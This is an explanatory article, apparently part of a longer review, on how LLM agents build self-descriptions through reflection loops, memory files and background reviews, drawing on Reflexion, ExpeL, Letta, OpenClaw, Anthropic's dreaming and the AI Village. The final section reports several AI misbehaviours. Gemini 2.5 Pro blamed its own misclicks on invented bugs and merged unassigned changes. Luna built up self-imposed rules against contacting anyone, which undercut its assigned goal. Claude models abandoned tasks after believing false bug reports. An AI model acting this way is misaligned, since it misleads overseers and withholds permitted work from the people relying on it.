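Another experiment removed parts of the loop on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust:

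| | With the agent's own tests | Without tests |
|---|---|---|
| With reflections | 68% | 52% |
| Without reflections | 60% | 60% (plain GPT-4) |

Each 8-point gap is only four problems, but it makes sense that self-criticism without tests did worse than no self-criticism. The agent couldn't tell whether its code was already correct, so it kept criticizing and editing code that had worked.

Studies differ on how much an agent gains merely from having another try. In Shinn and colleagues' HotPotQA experiment, agents without reflections never solved a question on a later attempt after failing it on the first. But in *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a GPT-4o mini agent with no memory of its failures went from 36% on the first attempt to 50% after five, while with reflections it reached 49%. On ALFWorld, the agent did slightly better with reflections after six attempts, at 76.1%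 against 74.6% without them.

Bai and colleagues then ran three newer models on WebShop and on MiniWoB, a collection of small web tasks. Reflexion beat plain retrying in four of the six combinations and lost in two. On WebShop, where Reflexion had failed in 2023, it raised GPT-5.4 nano's success rate from 39% to 55% but lowered GLM-4.7-FlashX's from 50% to 46%.

Their explanation is that a reflection commits the agent to one account of its failure. A correct account improves the next attempt, but an incomplete one may keep the agent on the wrong route when a fresh start would have found another. On ALFWorld, the agent with reflections solved 15 tasks that the agent without them missed, but missed 13 that the other solved. The best result, 81.3%, came from hiding the reflections on a random quarter of the retries. Most of these differences are within the margin of error, so they are better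 evidence of a trade-off than of an ideal setting.

### A self-model for one task

In one of *Reflexion*'s examples, an agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On its first attempt, it found both on desk 1, but it took the mug to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp there, where there was none. In its reflection, it concluded that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and added, "In the next trial, I will go to desk 1". On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug first, then switched on the lamp and succeeded.

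The reflection combines a fact about the agent's circumstances, a commitment and a diagnosis of the agent's error. It doesn't describe the agent's character or its general ability with household objects. The self-model covers only one mistake and lasts for a few attempts at most.

The diagnosis was also irrelevant. The order of the objects hadn't mattered, since the successful attempt used the same order as the failed one. The agent succeeded because it knew where the lamp stood. Reflexion relies on the agent to identify why it failed, which models often can't do. A successful retry doesn't show that the agent identified the cause correctly.

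In one HotPotQA example, the agent looked up the actor Gorden Kaye and gave a wrong answer. Its reflection recommended searching for Gorden Kaye, which the agent had already done. The agent then succeeded by searching for a different actor, Sam Kelly.

### ExpeL: rules for every task

*ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) extracts lessons meant to help with tasks the agent has never seen. The agent first practices on a set of training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it fails. This yields pairs of failed and successful trajectories for the same task. A language model then compares the trajectories in each pair, looks for common patterns in successes from different tasks, and keeps a list of general rules.

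The model can add a rule, edit one, vote for one or vote against one. A new rule starts with an importance of 2. Each edit or favorable vote adds 1, each vote against subtracts 1, and the program deletes any rule whose importance falls to 0. Zhao and colleagues added the votes because even a successful trajectory can contain poor choices and suggest a misleading rule.

The votes record how the model rated a rule, not whether tasks went better with it. Edits also count in a rule's favor, so a rule becomes harder to delete each time the model corrects it. The prompt tells the model not to mention the trials, because all rules should be "GENERALLY APPLICABLE". The rules therefore lack the pointers to evidence that *Generative Agents* kept, and a reader can't see which failures a rule came from.

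At test time, the ExpeL agent gets one attempt per task. Its prompt contains the full list of rules and a few successful trajectories from similar training tasks. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the actor, ExpeL solved 39% of HotPotQA questions, compared with 28% for the same agent without these rules and trajectories, and 59% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 40%. Reflexion solved 40% on HotPotQA and 54% on ALFWorld, but needed up to three retries.

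Some rules made the agent noticeably more sensible. After learning to consider an object's typical use, it looked for a pan on the stove burners before the drawers. Another rule told the agent to "consider the answer might be in the observations already made", and the agent began to give its most probable answer where it had previously said that the information wasn't available. HotPotQA scores a wrong guess no worse than an admission of ignorance, but the same rule could do harm in an agent that advises customers or edits medical records.

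While practicing, ExpeL's agent writes verbal reflections, a kind of self-criticism that helped it retry single tasks. ExpeL normally leaves these reflections out when it extracts rules from the agent's trajectories. When Zhao and colleagues included them, accuracy on HotPotQA fell from 39% to 29%, which erased nearly all of ExpeL's gain. They suspect that some of the reflections were hallucinated and misled the model that wrote the rules.

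### MetaReflection: instructions with a trial period

In *METAREFLECTION*, Gupta, Kirtania and colleagues (2024) build general lessons from verbal reflections and test each new version before keeping it. The agent attempts a small batch of training tasks and reflects on its failures. A language model then merges these reflections with the existing instructions into a new list that doesn't mention any particular case. The program keeps the new list only if the agent does better with it on the current batch and a few other tasks.

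The test is there because merging can make an instruction too general. One early instruction was to add a person's profession when searching for that person. After a failure with a film, the model might broaden this to adding contextual information when searching for any "specific entities". Gupta and colleagues point out that a weaker model may no longer be able to apply such vague advice to searches for people. Repeated rewriting can also degrade lessons in other ways.

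The instructions raised the accuracy of a GPT-4 agent that searches Wikipedia from 19.58% to 35.00% on HotPotQA. Both numbers are low partly because Gupta and colleagues picked questions that the agent kept failing at first but could solve after reflecting. This selection also favors a method based on reflection. Accuracy rose from 73.36% to 90.18% on finding security flaws in cloud configuration files, a task without that selection.

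Instructions worked better when they were generalized from several failures together. On HotPotQA, with the relevant passages in the prompt, accuracy was 20.67% without instructions, 24.67% with instructions built from one task at a time, and 52.00% with instructions built from batches of four. Single failures tended to produce long lists of very specific instructions.

By this stage, the word "I" has almost disappeared from the text. According to one learned instruction, a technically correct answer "may be marked as incorrect" if its wording differs from the expected answer. This began as criticism of the agent's own answers, but it describes the grader. It is useful as long as the grader requires exact matches, but it would make the agent needlessly fussy about wording with a user who doesn't.

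### Why wrong lessons cost more at wider scope

The expected cost of a wrong lesson is roughly

N × p × d

where N is the number of later attempts that have the lesson in the prompt, p is the share of those in which it changes what the agent does, and d is the resulting drop in the chance of success. Suppose d is 0.5. A bad reflection that misleads the agent on all of its next three retries costs 1.5 successes on average. A bad general rule that misleads it on only one task in ten costs 50 successes over 1,000 tasks. Correct lessons gain in the same proportion, which is the reason for widening their scope in the first place.

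Wrong lessons are also harder to identify when they apply to many tasks. In Reflexion, the agent immediately retries the task that the lesson is about, so useless advice leads to another failure. If an agent with twenty rules in its prompt fails a new task, any of the rules could be responsible, or none, which is the credit assignment problem applied to rules. MetaReflection's trial period helps, but it includes only five randomly chosen other tasks, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that such small samples make the results unstable.

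In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared both kinds of memory on a small model, Qwen3-8B, across five tool-use benchmarks. The model scored 40.2 on its own, 44.7 with Reflexion and 37.9 with ExpeL. Both methods lowered its score on the hardest benchmark, VitaBench, so narrow scope does not guarantee that a memory won't hurt performance. ExpeL's overall loss may be due more to the small model than to pooled rules. In Zhao and colleagues' ExpeL experiments, HotPotQA accuracy was 32% with rules written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 39% with rules written by GPT-4.

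A lesson applies most widely when a model is trained on it. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) uses a model's explanations of its own attempts as training data. Once a false explanation has shaped the model's weights, it can't simply be deleted like a false rule in a text file.

### Memento 2: a theory of stored cases

A loop can also store the records themselves instead of verbal lessons. *Memento 2* (Wang, December 2025), a theoretical paper, analyzes an agent whose memory consists of cases of the form (s, a, r, s′): a situation, the action taken, the reward and the situation that followed. Wang calls the whole cycle of reading and writing these cases "reflection", although the cases are closer to episodic records than to verbal lessons.

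The theory borrows from policy iteration, a standard method in reinforcement learning. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Policy evaluation estimates how well the current policy works, and policy improvement uses the estimate to choose better actions. For Wang, writing to memory is evaluation, because each case records how an action turned out. Reading is improvement, because the retrieved case changes the next action while the model's weights stay fixed. The agent's policy is

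π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

Here μ is the probability of retrieving case *c* from memory M, p is the probability that the language model takes action *a* after reading it, and the sum runs over all cases. The retrieval probability starts from similarity and shifts toward cases that have proved valuable:

μ(c) ∝ μ₀(c) · exp(Q(c) / α)

μ₀ reflects similarity, Q is the estimated value of retrieving the case, and α sets how much value counts. If two cases are equally similar, their values are 1 and 0, and α is 0.5, the agent retrieves the better one about 7.4 times as often. An empty "void case" lets the model rely on its own knowledge when nothing in memory is close.

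Wang proves that this agent approaches the best possible policy as its memory comes to cover every situation. The proof assumes informative rewards, a memory that changes slowly compared with the retrieval policy, a retriever that reliably finds nearby cases, and a model that acts almost optimally once it has read a case similar enough to the present situation. Much of the result depends on this last assumption, which requires the model to draw the right conclusion from the case.

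The result therefore doesn't show that Reflexion's self-criticism is accurate. "I called the date library and the test failed" is true whatever caused the failure, but "I failed because I was careless" is a claim about the cause, and the proof doesn't cover it.

### The six-entry log in this loop

Suppose that the three failed date tests in the coding agent's log were attempts at the same task, and that the memory holds three reflections. The loop might produce the following:

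| Entry | Likely reflection | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "I got the date wrong. Next time I will check the order of day and month." | A broken library shifted the date by one day |
| 2 | "The date is still wrong. I will convert it step by step." | The same library fault |
| 3 | "I swapped day and month. I will keep the original order." | The agent swapped day and month |
| 4 | None, because the tests passed | The agent refactored the code correctly |
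| 5 | None, because praise is not a failure | The user liked the speed |
| 6 | "I ran out of time. I will start on the main task sooner." | A one-hour limit cut the session off |

Reflexion has an advantage here over a program that sees only the log, because the self-reflection model reads the whole trajectory. It could detect that March 14 had turned into March 13. It would still have to attribute the error to the library rather than the agent's own code, and Dong and colleagues observe that when a model critiques its own failed attempt, it rarely contradicts a tool result that is wrong but well formed. The first reflection could even have caused the third failure, if its focus on the order of day and month led the agent to change an order that had been correct.

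ExpeL would have no date rule to extract yet, because it has no successful conversion to compare with the failures. If a fourth attempt passed after the agent switched to another library, the comparison would point to the library. MetaReflection might turn the three reflections into "Always check the order of day and month". It would keep that instruction because the agent would do better than before, even though the instruction would fix only the third failure and the library would still be broken.

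The Smallville program concluded from the same entries that the agent is quick, somewhat careless and good at refactoring. Reflexion never examines successes, so it produces no reflections about the agent's speed or refactoring. Its reflections describe particular acts, and the next test can provide evidence against them, whereas "careless" fits almost any later mistake. Both programs blame the agent for the library's fault. In Reflexion, that blame lasts only until the date task ends, unless another program collects the reflections and turns them into rules.

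## Identity files and memory reviews between sessions

A Reflexion agent loses its self-criticism when the task ends. Many agents from 2025 and 2026 work for the same user for months, so the programs that run them save text about the agent in files and load it into later sessions. Some of these programs also run a background job that rereads old sessions and reorganizes the files. The agent's self-model can therefore change during a session if the agent edits a file, or between sessions if the background job does.

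### The persona block

*MemGPT* (2023) took its design from operating systems, which move data between a computer's small, fast memory and its larger, slower disk. MemGPT moves text between the context window and outside storage in the same way, and the language model decides what to move. Older documentation for Letta, the agent platform that grew out of MemGPT, describes two sections of text, one about the user and one about the agent, called the "persona". Each held up to 2,000 characters, and the agent had one function for adding text and another for replacing it.

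Letta later turned these sections into general memory blocks. According to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, each block has a label, a description, a value and a size limit, and the program puts all of them at the start of the prompt. The default description of the persona block presents it as "guiding how you behave and respond". One sample value introduces a helpful assistant named Sam who enjoys solving users' problems, and another describes Sam as an "all-knowing sentient AI". The developer writes such text before the agent has done anything, so it isn't a reflection. It becomes part of a reflection loop once the agent edits it based on its work, which the agent can do unless the developer makes the block read-only.

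A block's label can be enough to prompt an agent to describe itself. Letta suggests adding a block called `emotional_state` or `performance_tracking` and watching agents start to use it. An empty block for emotions can lead an agent to make the same kind of guess as the Smallville query about Eddy's feelings.

In *How does memory work in Letta?*, a thread on Letta's forum, an agent described how its persona block had changed. The agent said it was too formal at first and then explained too much, until a person named Cameron adjusted the guidance on tone. After misunderstanding what a user was building, the agent itself recorded a lesson in a different block, which covers how users behave. If this account is right, the agent revised its own picture of other people, but a human made the change to its character.

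### SOUL.md and the running log

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and talk to through messaging apps. It keeps its self-description and memories in a folder of text files. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, `SOUL.md` holds persona, tone and boundaries, and `MEMORY.md` holds lasting facts and decisions. The running log is in separate dated files, one for each day.

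Other programs use the same file names differently. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (Menon, 2026) presents soul.py as a way to separate who an agent is from what it has experienced. In soul.py, `MEMORY.md` is the log itself, and the program adds to it after every exchange. Menon argues that an agent that loses one of the two files can rebuild some of its identity from the other, but leaves the question of how independent such files are to future experiments.

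| Text | Who can change it | When the model receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Letta persona block | The developer, and the agent unless the block is read-only | Every turn |
| OpenClaw `SOUL.md` | The user and the agent | Every normal session |
| OpenClaw `MEMORY.md` | The user, the agent and a nightly review | Private sessions with the user |
| OpenClaw daily notes | The user and the agent | After a search, or at the start of a session for the last two days |
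| soul.py `MEMORY.md` | The program, after each exchange, and the user | In full in version 0.1, by retrieval from version 1.0 |

The default identity file in OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with an invitation to the agent: "This file is yours to evolve. As you learn who you are, update it." It also includes a request that the agent tell the user about any change, but no request for evidence.

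OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* advises against using `SOUL.md` for a life story or a list of changes, and gives users a prompt for making the agent rewrite the file with strong opinions, humor and no corporate rules. If the file then contains "I have strong opinions", the sentence could come from the template, the user's prompt or something the agent noticed about itself. The wording is the same in all three cases, so the file can't serve as a record of what the agent has learned about its character.

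Letta has also moved to files. According to its *MemFS*, the persona block is now a file called `persona.md` in a folder tracked by the version-control program Git. The user can read and edit the file, and compare it with earlier versions if it drifts.

### Why text that is always loaded acts like an instruction

Suppose the sentence "I mishandle dates" is in both `SOUL.md` and an old daily note. The copy in `SOUL.md` is in the context window before the agent decides whether to take on a task. It is also in the system prompt, which normally holds the operator's instructions and which developers train their models to follow. OpenClaw relies on this and describes `SOUL.md` as the high-priority instruction layer. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, puts the text of `SOUL.md` first in the system prompt, in place of the default identity, with no surrounding text to explain what it is. The model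 therefore receives "I mishandle dates" as part of its assigned role, although someone may have written the sentence to record what happened on one day.

On ordinary turns, the agent has to use a search tool to read the copy in the daily note, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*. It finds the sentence only if it runs a search and the query matches. A search for "invoice" might miss the sentence even though invoices contain dates. If the search finds it, the sentence arrives as a tool result from a file with a date in its name, which shows that the sentence is old.

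The two forms of storage therefore tend to fail in opposite ways. If an agent runs 1,000 sessions and looks up dates in 50 of them, a false sentence in `SOUL.md` could do harm in all 1,000, while the same sentence in a daily note could do harm in about 50. A true and useful warning in the note would miss about 950 chances to help. Style suits permanent loading because it applies to nearly every reply, but a claim about one kind of task suits it only if the wording limits the claim to that task. Han and colleagues' persona experiments also showed that loading text doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

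The way files are loaded also affects which self-description an agent uses. OpenClaw cuts long files at 20,000 characters each by default, so the model may never see a sentence near the end of a long `SOUL.md`. To save space, OpenClaw also leaves `SOUL.md` out of the prompts of helper agents that an agent starts, so they work without the self-description. Hermes, from Nous Research, fixes the memory text in the system prompt when a session starts, so an agent that corrects a false statement about itself mid-session still has the old version in its system prompt until the next session.

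### Background reviews in Letta and OpenClaw

An agent in the middle of a task has little reason to tidy its memory. In April 2025, Letta (2025) gave that job to a separate "sleep-time" agent that worked in the background. The primary agent talked to the user but could not edit the memory blocks in its own context, so its first-person persona could contain sentences it had no part in writing.

*Optimizing `memory_persona` block*, another thread on Letta's forum, reproduces the background agent's default instructions, which tell it to consolidate memories, make inferences and identify patterns in the user's behavior. The instructions don't mention patterns in the agent's behavior, so this review should produce more statements about the user than about the agent.

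Letta now calls the process dreaming, and the primary agent can edit its memory again. Letta's *Memory & dreaming* describes background agents that review recent conversations after a set number of steps or whenever the program compacts the context window. The user can have the agent check the proposed changes before they take effect, but the agent doesn't ask the user to approve them. An agent with a mistaken view of itself would therefore be judging whether to correct that view.

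OpenClaw has a nightly review under the same name. Earlier documentation from OpenClaw describes it as off by default, but in OpenClaw's *Dreaming* it is on and starts at three in the morning. It has three phases. The "light" phase sorts recent notes and removes duplicates, the "REM" phase looks for recurring themes, and the "deep" phase scores the candidates and adds the best to `MEMORY.md`. The score is a weighted sum:

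| Signal | Weight |
|---|---|
| Relevance when retrieved | 0.30 |
| How often signals for the entry have accumulated | 0.24 |
| Number of different queries that found it | 0.15 |
| Recency | 0.15 |
| Recurrence over several days | 0.10 |
| Density of concepts | 0.06 |

A candidate must also pass separate minimums for score, number of recalls and number of different queries. These signals measure how useful an entry has been in lookups, so a false entry can score as high as a true one.

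OpenClaw protects the text more carefully after it has chosen the candidates. The model decides only whether to add, merge or replace entries, and the program writes the result from the stored entries, with the file and line numbers of each source. In *Generative Agents*, by contrast, the model wrote both the claim and the references to its evidence. OpenClaw also removes recalled memories from old transcripts before the review, so that the agent can't learn the same thing twice by reading its own notes. This prevents one of the ways Klaus's enjoyment of his book could have counted as new evidence.

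The program saves the previous `MEMORY.md` before it changes anything and rejects a rewrite that removes more than a quarter of the earlier entries. That limit applies to each rewrite separately, so if seven nightly rewrites each removed a quarter of the entries, about 13% of the original entries could be left.

OpenClaw's nightly review never writes to the identity file, `SOUL.md`. This restriction is sensible, but it leaves `MEMORY.md` with stricter checks than `SOUL.md`, which has more influence over the agent's manner. When the agent edits `SOUL.md`, the main safeguard is the template's request that it tell the user, plus a Git history if the user keeps one.

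### Anthropic's dreaming

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced its own version of dreaming for Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on the company's platform. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions and memory, extracts patterns and reorganizes the agents' stored memories.

The memory consists of text files in a store, which the program attaches to a session as a folder. According to Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, the system prompt contains only a short note with the store's name, location, description and access rights. The agent reads the files with its ordinary tools when it wants them. These files are therefore closer to OpenClaw's daily notes than to `SOUL.md`, although the developer can add an instruction to check the store before every task. The service keeps a version of every change and records which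 session made each of the agent's edits.

Anthropic's *Dreams* sets out the steps of a review:

1. The developer chooses one existing memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions.
2. The developer picks a Claude model and can add instructions, such as which topics to focus on.
3. The service copies the store. Over a period of minutes to hours, the model merges duplicates in the copy, replaces outdated entries and adds new insights from the transcripts.
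4. The developer attaches the new store to future sessions or discards it. The original store doesn't change.

According to the launch post, updates can be automatic or reviewed by a person. Given the documented interface, an automatic update presumably means that the developer's program attaches the new store without anyone reading it first. A person who does read it can also inspect the transcript of the memory review, which the service keeps. However, Anthropic doesn't describe links from individual memories to the sessions behind them, so checking one sentence could mean searching many session transcripts.

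The instructions steer the whole review and can't reliably change a particular line. An instruction such as "Delete the claim that I mishandle dates" would probably have no effect. Anthropic directs developers to a separate interface for editing individual memories.

Dreaming is still a research preview, even though the documentation now lists models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2. The published evidence that it works is thin. Anthropic reports that completion rates at Harvey, a legal AI company, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests, but its post doesn't specify the tasks or the starting rate. A sixfold rise is possible only from a rate below about 17%, so the agents must have been failing most of the tasks beforehand. Harvey's agents kept lessons about workarounds for file types and patterns in the use of particular tools. These lessons concern the agents' circumstances and procedures,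 and the result doesn't show whether the agents would describe their own abilities accurately.

### Whose self a pooled memory describes

Anthropic presents dreaming as a way to find patterns that no single agent could see, including recurring mistakes and preferences shared by a team. The same service lets a lead agent delegate work to specialists, each with its own model, prompt and tools. If a review combines their sessions and writes "I sometimes mishandle dates", it isn't clear what "I" refers to.

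Suppose ten agents each convert ten dates, and one gets eight wrong while the others make no mistakes. The pooled error rate is 8%, which is far too low for the agent that made the mistakes and too high for the other nine. After reading the sentence, those nine would become more hesitant about dates, and the error-prone agent would get a milder warning than it needs.

Pooling records across agents can also correct an agent's beliefs about itself. If ten agents all get dates wrong by exactly one day and all use the same library, the library is a more likely cause than any agent's carelessness. The comparison works best when the agents differ in other ways. Ten copies of one model might share a weakness in the model's weights, so their shared error wouldn't show whether the weights or the library caused it.

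The word "agent" can refer to a model, a combination of prompt and tools, one session, or a whole team. A pooled statement about ability needs to specify which of these it describes, as in "Sessions running this model swapped day and month in three of forty conversions". Facts about the shared environment don't need this. One of Letta's examples keeps the two kinds of information separate by giving each of two agents its own persona block and having them share only a block about the organization. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* suggests a similar separation of access, with a read-only store for an organization and writable stores for individual users.

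### Knowledge without the first person

*Use and Disuse* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) largely avoids the problem of "I" by dividing each memory into two parts. In its system, Hippocam, one component tracks the agent's current goal, a second condenses the messages from each finished task, and a third repeatedly condenses the older history. The third component's prompt calls for a "narrative" of what the agent did and a list of "knowledge", meaning what turned out to be true.

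The narrative is in the first person and becomes coarser every time the component rewrites it. The individual steps go first, and then the outcomes merge into the larger task that they served. For the coding agent, it might change as follows:

- First pass: "I ran the date-conversion test three times, and it failed each time. I then refactored the module, and all tests passed."
- Second pass: "I worked on date conversion without success and refactored the module."
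- Third pass: "I maintained the project's code."

Knowledge follows stricter rules. The model must write it "directly about its subject rather than about the Assistant" and keep the identifying details through every later pass. It may merge items that state the same thing and revise an item when newer information arrives. Each item also has a label of good, bad or neutral, depending on the outcome it describes. The model rewrites advice as description, so the lesson "always check the date library" would become "the date library returns the previous day", labelled "bad". The prompt forbids deriving anything that isn't already established in the memory, whereas *Generative Agents* required five new insights.

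These rules mostly exclude claims like "I am careless", and they would probably have kept Isabella's interest in literature out of the knowledge list unless she had already stated it as a conclusion. But they also exclude some accurate self-knowledge. If the agent does tend to swap day and month, that tendency can be recorded only in the narrative, which fades, or as an impersonal fact such as "swapping day and month produces a wrong date". The impersonal version is true for everyone, so the agent can't learn from it that it is especially likely to make the mistake.

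The main agent's prompt includes the line "You did that work and you wrote that memory", but a separate component wrote the memory while observing from outside. The prompt also describes memories as no less certain than tool results and instructs the agent not to reopen a source just to confirm something it already remembers. This saves time when a memory is accurate, but if it is wrong, the agent will probably act on the error until something goes wrong. The prompt does instruct the agent to trust a new observation over a memory that contradicts it.

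### What Hippocam's tests measured

Zeng and colleagues compared Hippocam with six other memory systems, all running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The six included ACE, which maintains a playbook of advice; A-Mem, which links related notes; and Letta.

| Test | No added memory | Best other system | Hippocam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks | 78.4% | 97.8% (ACE) | 97.8% |
| ScienceWorld, simulated experiments | 66.9% | 91.9% (ACE) | 81.9% |
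| StreamBench, diagnosis and choice of tools | 69.0% | 81.3% (Letta) | 81.7% |
| ScienceWorld, with memories only from ALFWorld | 48.8% | 62.7% (ACE) | 78.9% |
| LoCoMo, questions about old conversations | not reported | 67.5% (A-Mem) | 77.6% |
| MemoryAgentBench, facts that change | not reported | 44.3% (Letta) | 71.7% |

The results are strongest where an agent must carry knowledge into a new kind of task or keep track of changing facts. On StreamBench, Hippocam's lead over Letta is one task out of 300. All the numbers come from single runs, and the systems didn't use equal amounts of computation. Letta ran with the model's reasoning switched off because of how Letta calls tools, so its scores may understate what it can do.

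None of these tests isolates the rule about writing knowledge without the first person. The closest comparison, on ALFWorld, replaced Hippocam's method of condensing older history with ACE's playbook. The agent had a 97.8% success rate with the playbook, using 9.00 actions per task, and a 100% success rate with Hippocam's method, using 8.12. A plain summary also reached 100%, with 9.68 actions. Zeng and colleagues conclude that turning experience into explicit strategies brought no clear advantage here, which is reasonable given such small differences. Whether writing knowledge without the first person makes an agent's view of itself more accurate remains untested.

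In one case, the system did revise its account of failure. The agent used up its allowed actions looking for an apple, and later for a potato, without finding either. After the agent had found such objects in other episodes, the system attributed the earlier failures to the number of actions that searching takes. Another agent might have gone on believing that it was bad at finding food.

Such revisions were uncommon in the tool-choice tests. When the agent's tool call differed from the correct answer, the next round of condensing updated a concrete value in 3.4% of the related knowledge items, compared with 0.1% of items with no detected use. Unused knowledge hardly faded, with 95.8% of those items unchanged after each round. Disuse mainly weakens the narrative, although the paper's title suggests that it weakens memories in general. A false knowledge item that the agent never uses could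 therefore survive for a long time.

Hippocam also stores the original messages beneath each condensed version, and the agent can open them one layer at a time. When Zeng and colleagues removed this ability, accuracy on the longest MemoryAgentBench histories fell from 41% to 27%, because even careful summaries had left out details that the agent later needed.

### The six-entry log in these designs

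The coding agent's log would leave different traces in each system:

| Design | What it would probably keep |
|---|---|
| Letta persona block | "I should double-check dates", and perhaps "I work fast" |
| OpenClaw's nightly review | Nothing in `MEMORY.md` at first |
| Anthropic's dreaming, this session only | A note that date conversion often fails |
| Anthropic's dreaming, many sessions | Possibly the library fault and the one-hour limit |
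| Hippocam | "The date-conversion test returns a wrong date", labeled bad |

The effect of a persona block depends largely on what the agent writes in it. If the agent recorded its doubts about dates after the third failure, that single edit would add them to every later prompt, including prompts for work without any dates. Letta's background reviewer would more likely turn the praise in entry 5 into a statement that the user values speed.

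OpenClaw would keep all six events in the daily notes if the agent wrote them down, but none could reach the minimum number of recalls after one session. If date problems continued, the agent would repeatedly search for notes about them, and the failures would qualify for `MEMORY.md`. The agent would have little reason to look up a refactoring that worked, so the file would eventually contain more of its failures than its successes.

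Anthropic's dreaming has the best chance of finding the real causes if the developer includes enough sessions. A dozen sessions that all stop after sixty minutes point to a time limit, and dates that shift by one day in other sessions point to the library. Entry 6 alone can't establish either cause. But the developer's instructions could prevent the review from finding these patterns. The sample instruction in Anthropic's documentation tells the model to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes, so the review might drop the date failures before comparing them.

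Hippocam would describe the failing test without blaming the agent, unless the agent had already blamed itself while working. The component that condenses finished work would then treat the self-criticism as a conclusion and keep it. Hippocam would also probably merge entries 1 to 3 into one item because they look identical. If it did, the agent's own mistake in entry 3 would be recorded as the library's fault, and only someone who reopened the original messages could tell the two apart.

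## What agents come to believe about themselves and their situation

The log of one session supports only a few conclusions about an agent, but an agent that runs for months writes thousands of notes and can read its earlier notes as it writes new ones. One of the longest public records of such notes comes from the AI Village, a project of the nonprofit AI Digest in which models from several companies work on open-ended goals. Agents there have written about broken computers, a hidden adversary, their own growth and their duty not to bother people. In this section, an agent "believes" a statement only in the sense that it stores or repeats the statement and acts on it.

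### How agents in the Village remember

The Village started in April 2025 with four agents and had 27 by August 2026. Each runs a different model on its own computer, with internet access and a group chat. The organizers usually set a new goal every week, such as selling merchandise or reducing global poverty, and the agents keep their memories when the goal changes.

Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, lists what goes into an agent's prompt: the organizers' description of its situation and tools, its own memory, and recent events. The recent events include the agent's last actions and the thoughts that accompanied them. The memory procedure has four steps:

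1. After every 40 actions, such as clicks or messages, the program encourages the agent to use a "consolidate" tool.
2. The agent notes down everything it wants to remember from its current context.
3. The program adds the note to the end of the agent's memory and starts a new session.
4. If the memory has grown too long, the agent rewrites all of it in fewer words. The program rejects a version that is far too short.

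The trigger is therefore the number of actions, regardless of what happened during them. Events, plans and self-description are all in a single text that is in the prompt at every step, so the whole memory influences the agent as `SOUL.md` does in OpenClaw. According to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, that agent had taken about 358,000 computer actions by late November 2026. At one note per 40 actions, that comes to roughly 9,000 notes, and rewriting has condensed or dropped most of them.

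In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, found that when agents rewrite their memories, they are more likely to keep their conclusions than the doubts attached to them. During a session, an agent that isn't sure what it did can check its action log. After a few rewrites, it may have only the sentence "I checked the document thoroughly", with no sign of whether it read two pages or twenty. One agent, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote, "Tomorrow, I will read my own memory and I will believe it." The agents can search the Village's history, but they rarely go back to their old records.

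### Character, ability, circumstances and commitments

In its memory from November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro describes itself as a writer who has moved into engineering, and calls its recent history "a story of transformation forged in public failure". It lists the numbers of four merge requests (proposed changes to shared code) that failed in a row, and attributes the failures to overconfidence. Anyone can use the numbers to look up the requests, but nothing could confirm or refute the claim about transformation. According to AI Digest's less flattering summary of the same project, which a Claude model wrote, Gemini merged changes that nobody had assigned to it and approved another after checking three of its twelve items.

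The same memory includes the claim that a failure of the graphical interface forced the agent to work from the command line. This is at least partly true, since AI Digest confirms that Gemini had difficulties with text input and its browser.

Agents can also accumulate commitments. *AI Village reacts to HuggingFace incident*, a post by the organizers, describes how Luna, a GPT-5.6 model, filled its memory with its own rules against messaging or bothering anyone. These rules were stricter than the ones in its prompt, and together they worked against its assigned goal of reaching out to other AI agents, though each may have been reasonable when Luna wrote it.

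In Tekofsky, in *The Persona-lities of the AI Village*, one of the organizers, gives the clearest account of how a memory shapes character.

Suppose an agent has logged 37 errors in the user interface. When its next click fails, it assumes the interface is at fault again and logs a 38th. If a person then points out that the interface is fine and the agent clicked in the wrong place, the log will contain one correction and 38 entries that blame the interface, so the agent will probably still blame the interface in its next summary.

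The count of 38 entries is misleading because the entries aren't independent. A logged "interface error" is evidence of a fault only if the agent would have written something else after a misclick. If it would log "interface error" either way, 38 entries are no better evidence of a fault than one.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the hostile computer

Tekofsky's example comes from a real case in which the organizers had the agents compete at selling merchandise in June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to open an account with a printing service, then to publish its product and find its own files, and it blamed each problem on a bug. On July 9 it published a plea for human intervention, describing itself as "trapped by a series of catastrophic system failures." *Why we need a machine sociology #5* (Carrigan, 2026) reproduces the plea.

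The organizers stepped in the next day, restarted Gemini's computer and told Gemini it had been clicking on the wrong things. They later had it write up the episode as *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and added corrections. They attribute most of the "bugs" to misclicks and fields filled in wrongly, but acknowledge one real fault in the software that connected Gemini to its terminal. In the write-up, Gemini accepts the diagnosis and calls it humbling. But it still blames the browser's password manager, which had worked properly, and describes a race to list a T-shirt on the last day, although it had uploaded the shirt with five days to spare.

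By September, Gemini's memory included reminders not to get discouraged and not to blame outside causes for technical problems. Gemini kept reporting bugs, and other agents began to believe the reports. *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro* (Kozobarich and Horwitz) describes a week in which Gemini led the others in documenting 26 supposed bugs. The Claude models, usually steady workers, gradually stopped attempting some tasks because they had come to believe the environment was broken. Once several agents had repeated a claim, each could cite the others as evidence for it.

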